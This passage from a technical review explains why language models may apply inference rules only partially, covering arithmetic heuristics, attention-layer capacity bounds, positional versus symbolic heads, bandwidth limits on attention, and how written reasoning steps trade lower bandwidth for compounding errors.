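The two views differ on whether the heuristics cover every case. Heuristics that together always give the right answer implement the full rule, even if they look untidy. The model has a patchwork of partial rules if, for some groups of cases, no heuristic applies or the wrong ones outweigh the right ones. A convincing test would use the heuristics found inside the model to predict which cases it gets wrong, then check whether it fails on those and not on others.

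Nikankin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, comparing 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, so the model wasn't short of heuristics for them, but the neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly weaker. In the example above, this would mean that the model had the right patterns for 118 + 136, but their combined support for 254 was too weak.

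GPT-J's mistakes look similar. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. This is evidence against the explanation that GPT-J lacks a rule for carrying, as GPT-2 did for some column sums in the experiment with left-out cases. The errors may instead come from the helix. Numbers ten apart have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the line and the largest circle separate them, and a small error there is enough to produce the wrong answer.

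Neither result shows that the heuristics have no gaps. The first used a small sample, and both tested everyday numbers that probably appear often in training. Gaps are more likely for less familiar numbers, since a neuron for answers between 240 and 270 doesn't help with a sum in the thousands. A more informative test would be to train a model with a block of sums left out, catalogue its heuristics, and see whether the ones that would cover the missing sums are absent or only weak. Rewording the questions should help distinguish the two, because the answer may change with the wording if a heuristic is weak, while a gap should remain under any wording.

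Gaps are harder to avoid for inference rules than for arithmetic. A large enough collection of heuristics could cover all 90,601 pairs of numbers from 0 to 300. But modus ponens applies to any statements, including ones about things that don't exist yet, so no number of heuristics tied to particular subjects could cover every case. A model that applied the rule consistently would need at least some heuristics that respond to the form of the premises, as the circuits that match any symbol do.

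## How many relations an attention layer can hold

According to the capacity explanation, a rule may stay partial because an attention layer lacks the capacity to match every fact with the right condition. Adler gives a precise account of the capacity of a single layer's key-query channel.

### Recovering a graph from its items

Adler's task, relational graph recognition, uses a fixed graph of items and the relations between them, where each relation is an arrow, or edge, from one item to another. The layer's weights have to encode the whole graph. The layer then receives some of the items as input and has to identify which of the other input items each one points to.

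Suppose the items are countries and cities, and each country points to its capital. If the input is Lima, Japan, Oslo and Tokyo, the position for Japan has to select Tokyo, and the other three should select nothing. The input doesn't contain the fact that Tokyo is Japan's capital, so this relation has to come from the weights.

Each item u has a vector x_u that is d_model numbers long. A head scores the pair u and v as

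x_uᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_v

where W_Q turns vectors into queries and W_K turns them into keys. In the simplest version of the model, the layer takes the highest score from any head and reports a relation if that score is above a fixed threshold.

Each head compares items using only d_k numbers. In GPT-2 small, the main model that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) examine in *Talking Heads*, item vectors have 768 numbers and keys have 64. The matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ therefore has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64, so at least 704 of the 768 directions in an item vector have no effect on its query. Two items that differ only in those directions get the same query. The same is true of keys, though the directions may be different. A head can still distinguish more than 64 items, because their keys only have to be far enough apart, but the keys get closer together as the number of items grows.

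### Why more relations need more key dimensions

Adler proves that a layer capable of encoding any graph with m items and m′ relations needs a total key dimension of at least the order of

D_K ≈ (m′ / d_model) × log(m² / m′)

The simplest proof is by counting. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings, so they can't encode more than 1,024 things. A layer's queries and keys depend on 2 × d_model × D_K weights. If each weight reliably holds b bits, the layer has about 2^(2b × d_model × D_K) settings. Each graph needs its own setting, because a layer with fixed weights always gives the same relations.

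The number of graphs is the number of ways to choose m′ arrows from about m² possible ones. Its base-2 logarithm is roughly m′ log₂(m²/m′), so the layer needs

2b × d_model × D_K ≥ m′ log₂(m² / m′)

Dividing both sides by 2b × d_model gives the bound, with 1/(2b) as a constant. A second proof assumes that real relations score higher than absent ones by a fixed margin and that the weights stay below a fixed size, rather than assuming a fixed number of bits per weight.

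The table works through the formula for 10,000 items and a d_model of 512.

| Relations | m′ / d_model | log₂(m² / m′) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19.5 | 13.3 | about 260 |
| 20,000 | 39.1 | 12.3 | about 480 |

These figures show only how the minimum key dimension scales. Doubling the number of relations raises it by about 85%, and doubling d_model halves it. The figures don't estimate the key dimension a real layer would need, because the constant is unknown. In the counting proof, storing two bits in each weight would divide both products by four, and storing eight would divide them by sixteen.

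### Interference and the advantage of small heads

The bound depends on the total key dimension, so it doesn't favour many narrow heads over one wide head. Interference is the reason to prefer narrow heads, and Adler analyses it by constructing suitable weights by hand.

Suppose first that every item has its own dimension. The construction gives each target a random signature of d_k plus and minus ones, which serves as the target's key. Each source's query is the signature of its target. If the width d_k is 64, the right target scores 64 because every sign agrees. For a wrong target, agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, so the score is typically within about 8 of zero. A width proportional to log m is enough for a single head to match every source to its target among m items.

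When there are more items than dimensions, their vectors overlap. A query for Japan then contains a little of the queries for Peru, Norway and everything else, and each of these adds noise to the scores. If a head handles B targets, the noise is about

(B / d_model) × √(d_k log m)

while the right target's score is about d_k. To keep the noise well below that score, the head's width has to grow in proportion to (B / d_model)² × log m. The square makes large heads expensive. With 10,000 items and a d_model of 512, a single head needs a width of about 381 × log m, constants aside. Twenty heads that each handle about 512 targets need only about log m each, or 20 × log m in total.

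Splitting the work helps because each head picks up noise only from its own share of the targets. This benefit also requires some competition between heads or items, such as taking the highest score or applying softmax. If the layer added all the raw scores, many narrow heads would be equivalent to one wide head, with the same noise. The calculation applies to this way of building the weights, and a different design for a single head might do better.

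For graphs with few relations per item, the construction's total key dimension matches the lower bound apart from a constant. In the original transformer and GPT-2 small, the total key dimension equals d_model. If this is also true of wider models, the number of relations a layer can hold grows roughly with the square of its width, so a layer ten times as wide could hold about a hundred times as many.

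### Thresholds in trained layers

Adler then trained small attention layers to test whether they behaved as predicted. Each graph had 64 to 512 items, and every item pointed to exactly one other, so no head had to attend to several targets at once. The items had fixed random vectors with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions, and each input contained 16 items. The score was F1, which penalizes both missed relations and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither.

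F1 rose sharply over a narrow range of total key dimensions. The smallest dimension that gave an average F1 of 0.99 followed m log m / d_model, which accounted for 94% of its variation across graph sizes. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m / d_model, and the heads were narrow, with a median width of 11. A single head often failed to reach 0.99 at any size tested. In graphs with more relations per item, the threshold depended on the number of relations, not the number of items.

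Softmax raised the necessary key dimension but didn't remove the advantage of multiple heads. The advantage also appeared when the layer had to retrieve a vector from the right item instead of just identifying that item.

The most realistic experiment used a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's word vectors, which stayed fixed during training. Each of 6,144 words had a stored successor. The input listed 16 pairs of words followed by a single word, and the answer was the partner of that word's successor. The layer had to combine a relation in its weights with a pairing in the prompt, much as a model combines general knowledge with facts stated in a prompt.

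With two or more heads, accuracy rose smoothly as the total key dimension went from 64 to 512, where it was approaching its maximum. Layers with too little capacity therefore still got many answers right. Single heads with a total key dimension of 256 or 512 either scored close to zero or got stuck at about 81%, depending on the run. The runs that scored near zero had the same capacity as those that reached 81%, so low accuracy can result from failed training rather than too little capacity, even in an experiment designed to measure capacity.

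### How overload could make a rule partial

Suppose a prompt contains the rule "If a vehicle is parked at the barrier, the light turns red" and the fact "A lorry is parked at the barrier." To apply the rule, a model has to treat the lorry as a vehicle. One way to do this is for an attention head at "lorry" to attend to "vehicle", which requires the layer to store a relation between the two words. The same layer also has to store relations for cars, vans and buses, along with thousands unrelated to transport.

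If the layer is overloaded, interference can raise the score of a wrong word above that of the right one. For example, if the query from "lorry" gives "vehicle" a score of 5.0 and "barrier" a score of 5.3, softmax over these two words gives "barrier" 57% of the attention and "vehicle" 43%. If the query from "car" gives "vehicle" 6.0 and "barrier" 4.0, "vehicle" gets 88%. The model would apply the rule to cars but might not apply it to lorries, although both prompts have the same form.

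Unlike random slips, errors of this kind should recur for particular pairs of words and depend on which other words are present. The other words matter because, as Adler points out, removing items from the input only removes possible distractors. If "barrier" is the only word that outscores "vehicle", the lorry problem should disappear when "gate" replaces "barrier" in the prompt.

The theorem doesn't predict which relations a layer would lose. Common ones may be safer, since seeing them more often in training could widen their margins, but that is a guess. An F1 score can't test it because, like average accuracy, it doesn't show whether the same relations fail every time.

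It is also unclear whether real models are near the limit. Adler argues that researchers can't simply count the relations in a trained model, because the model stores them in overlapping directions and its heads do different things in different contexts. There is some indirect evidence of spare capacity. Earlier researchers found they could remove many heads from trained models with little loss, which Adler takes as a sign that those models had more capacity than they needed. A large model also has dozens of layers, so relations that don't fit in one could be stored in another.

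### Whether scarcity favours general rules

The larger problem with the capacity explanation is that it treats a rule as an arbitrary list of relations. The counting proof requires a layer that could encode any graph with m′ relations, and nearly all such graphs are irregular, so they can't be described more briefly than by listing their relations. A regular graph, such as one defined by a rule, can have just as many relations and need far less space.

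An attention head can match identical words without storing a separate match for each word in the vocabulary. If the condition and the fact are both "the motor runs", the head only has to find the same words again. It can use the same projection for queries and keys, much like the copying network that Song and colleagues studied. If word vectors point in roughly random directions, a width proportional to log m is enough for m items. An irregular graph with one relation per item needs about m / d_model times that width, or about 20 times for 10,000 items and a d_model of 512.

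Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, show that even a head with two dimensions can match every symbol in a fixed alphabet. The symbols sit around a circle, so that each one scores highest with itself. The cost is precision. With equally spaced symbols and scores between −1 and 1, the gap between the right symbol and its neighbour is at most

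1 − cos(2π / number of symbols)

This gap is 0.29 for 8 symbols but only 0.002 for 100 and 0.00002 for 1,000. A head can enlarge a small gap by scaling up its scores, but that takes large weights and leaves little tolerance for noise. General matching therefore also has a capacity limit, although it is much looser than the limit for irregular relations.

A layer that is short of space could therefore free some by replacing thousands of separate relations with one matching operation, so limited space might make a model more likely to learn the full rule.

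Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a process of this kind in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In grokking, a network first fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples, then does well on those too after much more training. They propose that the network contains two circuits, one that memorises examples and one that generalises. The memorising circuit develops faster, but the generalising one is more efficient, meaning it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, gradually shifts the network towards the efficient circuit.

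A memorising circuit needs more weight for each extra example, while a general circuit handles new examples without changing. Memorising should therefore take less weight than the general rule below some critical dataset size, and more weight above it. Varma and colleagues derived two new predictions from this and confirmed both. When they continued training a network that had already generalised on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising and did badly on new examples. When they trained a network on a dataset close to the critical size, it improved late in training but reached only 83% on the test.

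On this account, a network at 83% has the full rule, but memorised answers sometimes override it, which makes the rule look partial. The remedy would be more data rather than more capacity. Inference rules should suit this remedy because they apply to an unlimited number of statements. Varma and colleagues note that when a task has few possible inputs, there may never be enough data to make memorising less efficient than using the rule.

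The argument has gaps, though. In their theory, the scarce resource is the total size of the weights, not the number of key dimensions, and a network could be short of one and have plenty of the other. The theory also assumes that training can find the general circuit. And a circuit that is efficient on the training data isn't necessarily correct everywhere. When Hu and colleagues left a block of modular additions out of the training data, small transformers still failed inside the block.

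Evidence on how size affects the generality of attention heads is mixed. The looped model discussed earlier was more consistent than the standard one despite having fewer separate weights. This fits the idea that having fewer weights helps, but the looping itself may explain the difference.

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), the larger of two models had the more general heads, the reverse of what we'd expect if scarcity favoured general mechanisms. The paper examines heads that attend to words that settle an ambiguity, such as "swung" in "He swung the bat", which rules out the animal. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, almost entirely separate sets of heads attended to such words when they were verbs and when they were nouns. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, some heads attended to them whatever their part of speech, though these heads seemed to prefer some kinds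 of word. But the two models differ in much more than key dimension, and attention to a word doesn't prove that a head uses it.

### Narrow channels between heads

Trained models do contain mechanisms that are general but have limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that "inhibition heads" stop a later "mover head" from copying the repeated name, "John", so that it copies "Mary". The researchers wanted to know how the inhibition heads pass this signal to the mover head.

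They split each head's weight matrix into 64 components, each of which reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to one direction. Usually only one component of an inhibition head had a strong connection to the mover head. In one head, this connection was five standard deviations stronger than the average component's. Removing the strongest component from one head typically weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%.

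This one-dimensional signal represents a name's position rather than its identity. When the researchers scaled it in one direction, the mover head avoided the first name, and scaling it in the other direction made the head avoid the second. They had replaced the head's whole output with the signal, so none of the information came from the names. The mechanism can therefore work for any pair of names, as a general rule should.

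This mechanism works less well for longer lists. GPT-2 small read a list of objects, then a second list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. With only one inhibition component, the researchers could direct the mover head to the first or last object but not reliably to those in between. With three, they could also direct it to the objects in between, because different regions of the three-dimensional space corresponded to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, these regions became small and began to break up.

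This capacity limit concerns the number of items a model can point to within a prompt, while Adler's concerns the number of relations in its weights. It also shows that inconsistent answers needn't come from a patchwork of separate mechanisms. A model that relies on this same mechanism for every object will still fail more often when the object is in a long list.

The channel could have carried a better signal than the one GPT-2 small produced, so lack of room doesn't explain all the errors either. When the researchers moved the signal to the region for the right object, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the region, so this isn't a way to fix the model.

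### Heads that match by position or by content

Some limits on an attention head do not depend on its width. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes positional heads, whose scores depend only on where a word is, from symbolic heads, whose scores depend only on what the word is. If two words swap places, a positional head's scores at each position stay the same, while a symbolic head's scores move with the words.

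An attention head can't usefully be both positional and symbolic on the same input. If its scores stay in place when the words are reordered and also move with the words, every word must have the same score. The paper proves a more general version, in which a head that is nearly positional and nearly symbolic must attend almost evenly to everything. In Gemma-2-2B, on a prompt listing the favourite colours of 256 people, a head that scored highly on both measures spread its attention almost evenly.

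The 2026 paper on positional and symbolic heads tracks these roles during training. The researchers trained transformers with 12 layers and one head per layer on two tasks with the same structure. In one, each number tells the model how many places to jump back. In the other, each pair of letters points to an earlier pair that begins with the right letter. Accuracy peaked only when the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number task needed both kinds of head, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones.

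Applying a rule may likewise require some heads that match content and others that track position. Two layers with the same total key dimension but different numbers of heads could then differ in what they can do, and Adler's bound doesn't capture this.

Symbolic matching also held up far better on longer inputs. The model trained on the letter task stayed above 90% on sequences of up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length, while the model trained on the number task could hardly handle longer sequences. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar contrast when they answered one-step versions without reasoning first. With 100 symbols, all three scored above 65% on the letter task and below 10% on the number task. The researchers didn't identify the heads responsible in these models, but the results fit the idea that a partial rule tied to layout, such as "look for the fact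 right after the rule", would break down sooner than one that matches content. The next section, on bandwidth, covers how length itself affects attention.

### Where MLPs come in

Models may keep inference rules apart more in their MLPs than in their attention layers. In *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on mathematical derivations that used seven rules, including differentiation and integration. They compared gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights in training. If examples of one rule change the weights in similar ways, and examples of different rules change them in unrelated ways, learning one rule shouldn't disturb another. By this measure, the MLPs separated the rules better than the attention layers.

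This is weak evidence about rules in the sense that matters here. It comes from a case study of one small model on one task, and the comparison measured how well examples of the same rule agreed, which isn't quite the same as how far apart different rules were. Zhang and colleagues also define a rule as a memorised pattern of inputs and outputs. The fine-tuned model got 38% of test derivations right when the variables were familiar and less than 2% when they weren't, so any separation between its rules didn't make them general.

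If MLPs hold much of what distinguishes one rule from another, a limit on the key-query channel can explain only some failures. The limit would matter most when a model selects the wrong fact. Adler argues that the later parts of a layer can strengthen or pass on what attention selects but can't reliably correct a systematic mistake in selection. The one-layer transformer in the capacity experiments had an MLP only 16 units wide, to keep the bottleneck in attention. It remains open how much a full-sized MLP, or another layer of attention, could make up for a wrong selection.

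## How much information attention can carry, and what written steps change

A model whose weights contain an inference rule can still fail to apply it if attention doesn't bring the right facts together. Causal masking makes it harder to combine them when the prompt gives the rules before the question, because what the model computes at the rules' positions can't depend on the question and has to work for any question that might follow.

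Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argue that language models have a small "effective bandwidth", meaning that they can accurately pass only a little information from earlier positions to later ones. To work out which problems this would make hard, they define a simplified transformer called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. It cuts the prompt in two at some point, into a prefix and a suffix, and has three parts:

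- The prefix oracle reads only the prefix and sends on a summary of at most a bits.
- The attention function reads the suffix and picks up to b tokens from the prefix. It decides on each token separately, without seeing the others.
- The suffix oracle gives an answer based on the suffix, the summary and the chosen tokens.

A BAPO with bandwidth (a, b) solves a problem if its answer is right for every input and every cut. If the attention function picks more than b tokens, the answer must be right whichever b of them get through. A problem is "BAPO-easy" if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and "BAPO-hard" if the bandwidth has to grow with input length. The three parts can do any calculation, so a BAPO can fail only because information is missing.

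### Looking up one rule and following a chain

Suppose the prefix contains a thousand rules of the form "if A, then B", each with a different condition, and each rule counts as one token. The suffix is "Switch 1 is on. What follows?" The attention function selects the rule whose condition is "switch 1 is on", and the suffix oracle returns that rule's conclusion. A bandwidth of (0, 1) is enough for any number of rules.

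Attention has to carry more information when the answer depends on a chain of rules. Suppose three switches each turn on a different relay, the three relays each open a different valve, and the three valves each light a different lamp. The prefix contains these nine rules, and the suffix contains the question "Does switch 1 light lamp 2?" The question mentions switch 1 and lamp 2, so the attention function can pick the first and last rules of the chain. But the relay rule that matters depends on which relay switch 1 turns on, and the function evaluates each rule separately, so it would have to pick all three relay rules.

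Alternatively, the prefix oracle can work out which lamp each switch leads to and send the result. Three switches can pair with three lamps in 6 ways, so sending the result takes 3 bits. Ten switches can pair with ten lamps in 3,628,800 ways, which takes 22 bits, and a hundred switches would take 525 bits.

Deciding whether a chain of one-condition rules leads from one statement to another is a case of reachability, the problem of deciding whether a network has a route between two points. Schnabel and colleagues prove that reachability is BAPO-hard. For any whole number c of at least 3, a BAPO fails on a network with m links if a grows more slowly than m^(1/c) × log m and b grows more slowly than m^(1 − 2/c). With c = 3, these limits are m^(1/3) × log m bits for a and m^(1/3) tokens for b.

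The proof constructs prompts that a given BAPO can't distinguish. One example uses ten parallel chains of 100 statements each (990 rules in total) and a BAPO with a bandwidth of 18 bits and one rule.

1. There are 100 possible questions, since each asks about one of ten starting statements and one of ten final statements. For each question, find a rule that the attention function would pick and put it in every version of the prompt. This fixes at most 100 rules and makes attention useless, because it now brings across the same rule in every version.
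2. The 990 rules form 99 layers of ten, each linking one stage of the chains to the next. With only 100 fixed rules, at least one layer must have nine or more that are still free.
3. Rearranging the links in nine free rules gives 362,880 versions of the prompt, each of which pairs starting and final statements differently.
4. A summary of 18 bits has only 262,144 possible values, so two of these versions must have the same summary.
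5. The two versions disagree about whether some starting statement leads to some final statement. If the suffix asks about that pair, the BAPO has the same question, summary and rule in both cases. It therefore gives the same answer to both, and one of those answers is wrong.

A real transformer can use the result of one lookup to direct the next, as Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding model does from layer to layer. Schnabel and colleagues therefore also analysed a BAPO with a fixed number of successive rounds of attention. Reachability remained hard, because the attention function can still read only a small fraction of the links in a large network.

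### How well the theory predicts failures

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family. The inputs had about 6 to 200 items, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning. In the reachability task, the prompt listed the links in two separate chains of points, and the models had to say whether one point led to another.

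Most models did well at every length on BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding an item in a list or checking whether two lists were identical. On BAPO-hard tasks, accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at length 200 even the larger models did no better than guessing. More realistic tasks gave similar results. Models were much better at finding the one negative hotel review in a set than at deciding whether most reviews were positive. They also had trouble tracking a value through a chain of assignments in Python code, which is a form of reachability.

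The theory and the experiments match less closely than they appear to. The proof requires a growing number of parallel chains, but the test problems always had two, so the theorem doesn't strictly imply that models should fail on them. Models also had difficulty with one BAPO-easy task, which was to check whether two sets shared a member when the prompt gave each set as a list of ones and zeros marking which items it contained. The paper suggests that the way models represent positions probably explains that failure. Altabaa and colleagues also report transformers that can tell whether a string has more ones than zeros, although this task is BAPO-hard.

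That last task is also an example of a "hard" problem that needs little information. To find the majority in a string of 200 ones and zeros, the prefix oracle needs to send only the number of ones so far, which takes 8 bits. Whether a transformer could fail for lack of 8 bits depends on how much information a layer can carry.

### How much one layer can carry

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, calculate an upper limit on how much information one attention layer can carry. Their task is function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a prompt lists each person's mother and each person's job, then asks for the job of John's mother. The layer has to give the answer at the position of "John".

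The query at that position can find the sentence that names Helen as John's mother. But it can't search for Helen's job, because it was computed before the model connected John with Helen. With only one layer, the position would have to collect a summary of everyone's job and pick out Helen's from that.

An attention head's output is a weighted average, so the job sentences affect it only through two quantities: a weighted sum of their values, which is d numbers long, and the total of their weights, which is one number. If the layer has H heads and stores each number in p bits, the summary is at most H(d + 1)p bits. There are nⁿ ways to assign n possible jobs to n people, so a complete list takes n log₂ n bits. The layer therefore can't answer every such question if

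H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

For the original transformer's 8 heads of width 64, at 16 bits per number, the left side is 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. For 1,000 people the right side is about 9,966 bits, so the layer is 1,646 bits short. Peng and colleagues show that the error rate over random lists and questions is then at least the shortfall divided by 3n log₂ n, or about 5.5% here. With these settings, the limit first applies at 855 people.

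A layer's real limit is probably much lower, because a weighted average is a poor way to pack a list into a few numbers. But 8,320 bits is about a thousand times the 8 bits needed for the majority task. If GPT-4o fails at that task for lack of bandwidth, its effective bandwidth must be far below what its architecture seems to allow. Schnabel and colleagues acknowledge this gap, say they don't know its cause, and suggest that low bandwidth might help models generalise. "Effective bandwidth" is therefore better understood as a description of trained models' behaviour than as a fixed limit of the hardware or architecture, and training may keep it low.

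*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives some theoretical reason to expect attention to carry little information in models that work at any length. It studies idealised transformers whose heads can use position only to attend to nearby tokens or to spread attention over a repeating pattern. For an input of 2N tokens, the second half needs only C log N bits from the first half, where C depends on the transformer but not on N. That is enough to convey a count, but not to record where each of many chains leads.

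The function composition result also applies only to a single layer. In a two-layer model, the first layer can bring "Helen" to John's position and the second can then look up her job. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to several layers, so it can't explain why a model with dozens of layers fails at a two-step inference.

### Longer chains and more layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to several layers. They study a chain of L functions in a prompt that lists the functions in reverse order of use. They prove that a causally masked transformer with L layers can't solve every such problem if

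Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. With one more layer, even a very small transformer can solve them all.

The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it does not apply to prompts of realistic length. For two layers with the original transformer's heads and 16-bit numbers, Hdp is 8,192 and the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than 10^1,000 tokens. The proof also relies on causal masking. Without the mask, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of L. This is consistent with Vompa and Tammet's finding that removing the mask helped small transformers with Horn-clause problems, although their problems were far shorter.

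Peng and colleagues also have a result for any fixed number of layers, concerning Horn-SAT, the problem of whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true together, which forward chaining can decide. They show that a computer can reproduce a transformer's calculation with memory proportional to only the logarithm of the prompt's length, by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them. Most complexity theorists believe that this is too little memory for reachability, and Horn-SAT is at least as hard. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve every reachability or Horn-SAT problem without writing intermediate steps.

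This result formalizes the depth limit on forward chaining mentioned earlier, but it depends on unproven conjectures and doesn't give the length at which a model should start to fail. According to Peng and colleagues, it applies only when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 17 for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. It therefore can't explain why a large model fails on a two-step problem.

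### When one fact has to change the answer

If a rule has two conditions, removing one fact from a long prompt can mean that the rule's conclusion no longer follows. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows why such cases might be hard for a transformer. Changing one token other than the last changes the vector at the final position by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the input length.

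The reason is that softmax divides attention among all positions. Suppose a head gives the relevant fact a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. The fact's share of the attention is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

The fact's share of attention is 60% in a prompt of 100 tokens, 13% at 1,000 and 1.5% at 10,000. A model with fixed weights can give the fact a higher score, but in a long enough prompt the other tokens will still outweigh it.

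Hahn applies this result to parity, the problem of whether a string contains an even number of ones. Parity matters for logic because evaluating nested negations ("it is false that it is false that…") requires working out whether their number is even. As the strings get longer, a transformer's predictions on this task approach chance. Hahn also proves that a transformer with "hard" attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score, can't compute parity for long strings.

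In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) respond to Hahn by constructing a two-layer transformer with ordinary softmax attention that computes parity correctly for strings of any length. This doesn't contradict Hahn's result, because the probability the model assigns to the right answer falls toward one half as strings get longer, but always stays above it.

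The loss of confidence is also avoidable. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change in a vector can't have an arbitrarily large effect at the next step. Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and can magnify small differences. In its exact form, it breaks Hahn's assumption. Practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Chiang and Cholak's model was more confident than without normalisation, but its confidence still fell as inputs got longer.

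They also propose multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the input's length. If the relevant token scores 2 before this scaling and every other token scores 0, the relevant token's share of attention in an input of n tokens becomes n² / (n² + n − 1), which is 99% at 100 tokens and 99.9% at 1,000. The scaling helped trained transformers handle longer inputs, both in machine translation and on a simple task that depends on a single token.

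Chiang and Cholak found that transformers couldn't learn parity in training, even though their hand-built model proves that suitable weights exist. Lack of capacity can't explain this failure if the trained network is at least as large as the hand-built one.

### How written steps reduce the load

With chain of thought, a model doesn't have to follow a whole chain of rules before it starts to answer. In the example with the switches, it can write "relay 3 is on", then look up the rule for relay 3 and write "valve 1 is open". Each step requires only a lookup, which needs little bandwidth, and the model can take more steps than it has layers.

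Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO writing intermediate steps can solve any decidable problem with a bandwidth of only (2, 3). A decidable problem is a yes-or-no problem that some computer program can always answer correctly. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and changes one symbol at a time on a long tape. After each machine step, the BAPO writes out a new copy of the whole tape.

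Most of the tape stays the same from one copy to the next, so writing each symbol requires very little information. The attention function picks three tokens from the previous copy: the symbol in the same place, the one before it, and a marker that shows the machine's state and position. The prefix oracle's two bits give the symbol the machine is reading, if that isn't already in the suffix. The suffix oracle can then compute what to write next.

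This method can be very slow. For a tape of 1,000 symbols and a program that takes 10,000 steps, the BAPO would write about 10 million tokens. The theorem shows that every decidable problem remains solvable at low bandwidth, but not that training would lead a model to a suitable procedure or that the procedure would be short enough to use. One-condition rules allow a much shorter method, in which the model only has to write each new conclusion.

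In the experiments, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 1.5 improved modestly on shorter BAPO-hard problems when they could write up to about 250 words before answering, but their accuracy still fell substantially on longer ones. The word limit may partly explain this, because each chain in the largest reachability problems had about 100 points, and listing them would use up much of the limit.

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, two reasoning models from 2025, had no such limit. Both did very well on the BAPO-hard problems, o3 especially, but they often used thousands of tokens and sometimes more than 10,000. This is what we'd expect if written steps relieve a bandwidth limit. But these models were also trained differently, presumably in ways that taught them to use written steps well, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

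Peng and colleagues prove that if a single layer has to apply a function many times in succession, the number of written steps it needs grows at least in proportion to √(n / Hdp), where n is the number of items the function covers. The proof uses √(n / Hdp) / 100 successive applications. For the original transformer's heads, with 16-bit numbers, that is less than one application unless n exceeds about 82 million, so the result doesn't constrain ordinary prompts.

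A model may also write steps and then not use them, as Dziri and colleagues' multiplication results suggest. To check for this, *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after correct steps, steps with one small error, and irrelevant text of the same length. If the model relies on the steps, the correct ones should help and the small error should change the answer. The paper doesn't report any results from this test.

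### Errors in long chains

Writing out steps reduces the information each step needs, but it gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If each step is correct with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ, as in Dziri and colleagues' formula.

| Reliability per step | Steps for a 50% chance of no errors | Chance of no errors in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
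| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

Reducing the error rate to a tenth lets a model complete chains about ten times as long. A small improvement in reliability can therefore look like a sudden new ability on long problems, even if the model applies the same rule as before.

Checking can make a model much more reliable over many steps. A model that makes errors in 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps correctly. If it catches and corrects nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and that chance rises to 90%. If it instead tries each step three times and takes the majority answer, the chance is about 97%, as long as the errors are independent.

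That condition fails if the model has a partial rule. Suppose one model makes random errors in 1% of steps, while another always fails on a particular 1% of rules and never on the rest. On chains of 100 different rules chosen at random, both succeed about 37% of the time. If each model instead applies one randomly chosen rule 100 times, the first still succeeds about 37% of the time, but the second succeeds 99% of the time. Repeated attempts would help the first model but not the second, which would make the same mistake each time. Writing out the steps doesn't complete a partial rule, and a longer chain is more likely to include a case the rule doesn't cover.

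Later steps in a chain may also be less reliable than earlier ones, because each written step lengthens the text that attention has to search. If the error rate rose steadily from 0.01% on the first step to 1% on the hundredth, the chance of getting all 100 steps right would be about 60%, compared with 99% if the rate stayed at 0.01%.

Final accuracy doesn't show which of these patterns a model follows. To complete 90% of 99-step chains without an error, a model needs a reliability of about 99.9% per step. We can't conclude that o3 was this reliable on the reachability problems, because it may have corrected its mistakes. GPT-5.4's earlier results on lines of up to 2,048 people don't establish per-step reliability either, because a shortcut in that task lets a model answer without following the chain. To measure reliability directly, researchers would need problems without shortcuts and a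 record of where the first error occurs. They could then check whether errors become more common with length or keep happening on the same rules.

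## Whether training, rather than capacity, leaves rules partial

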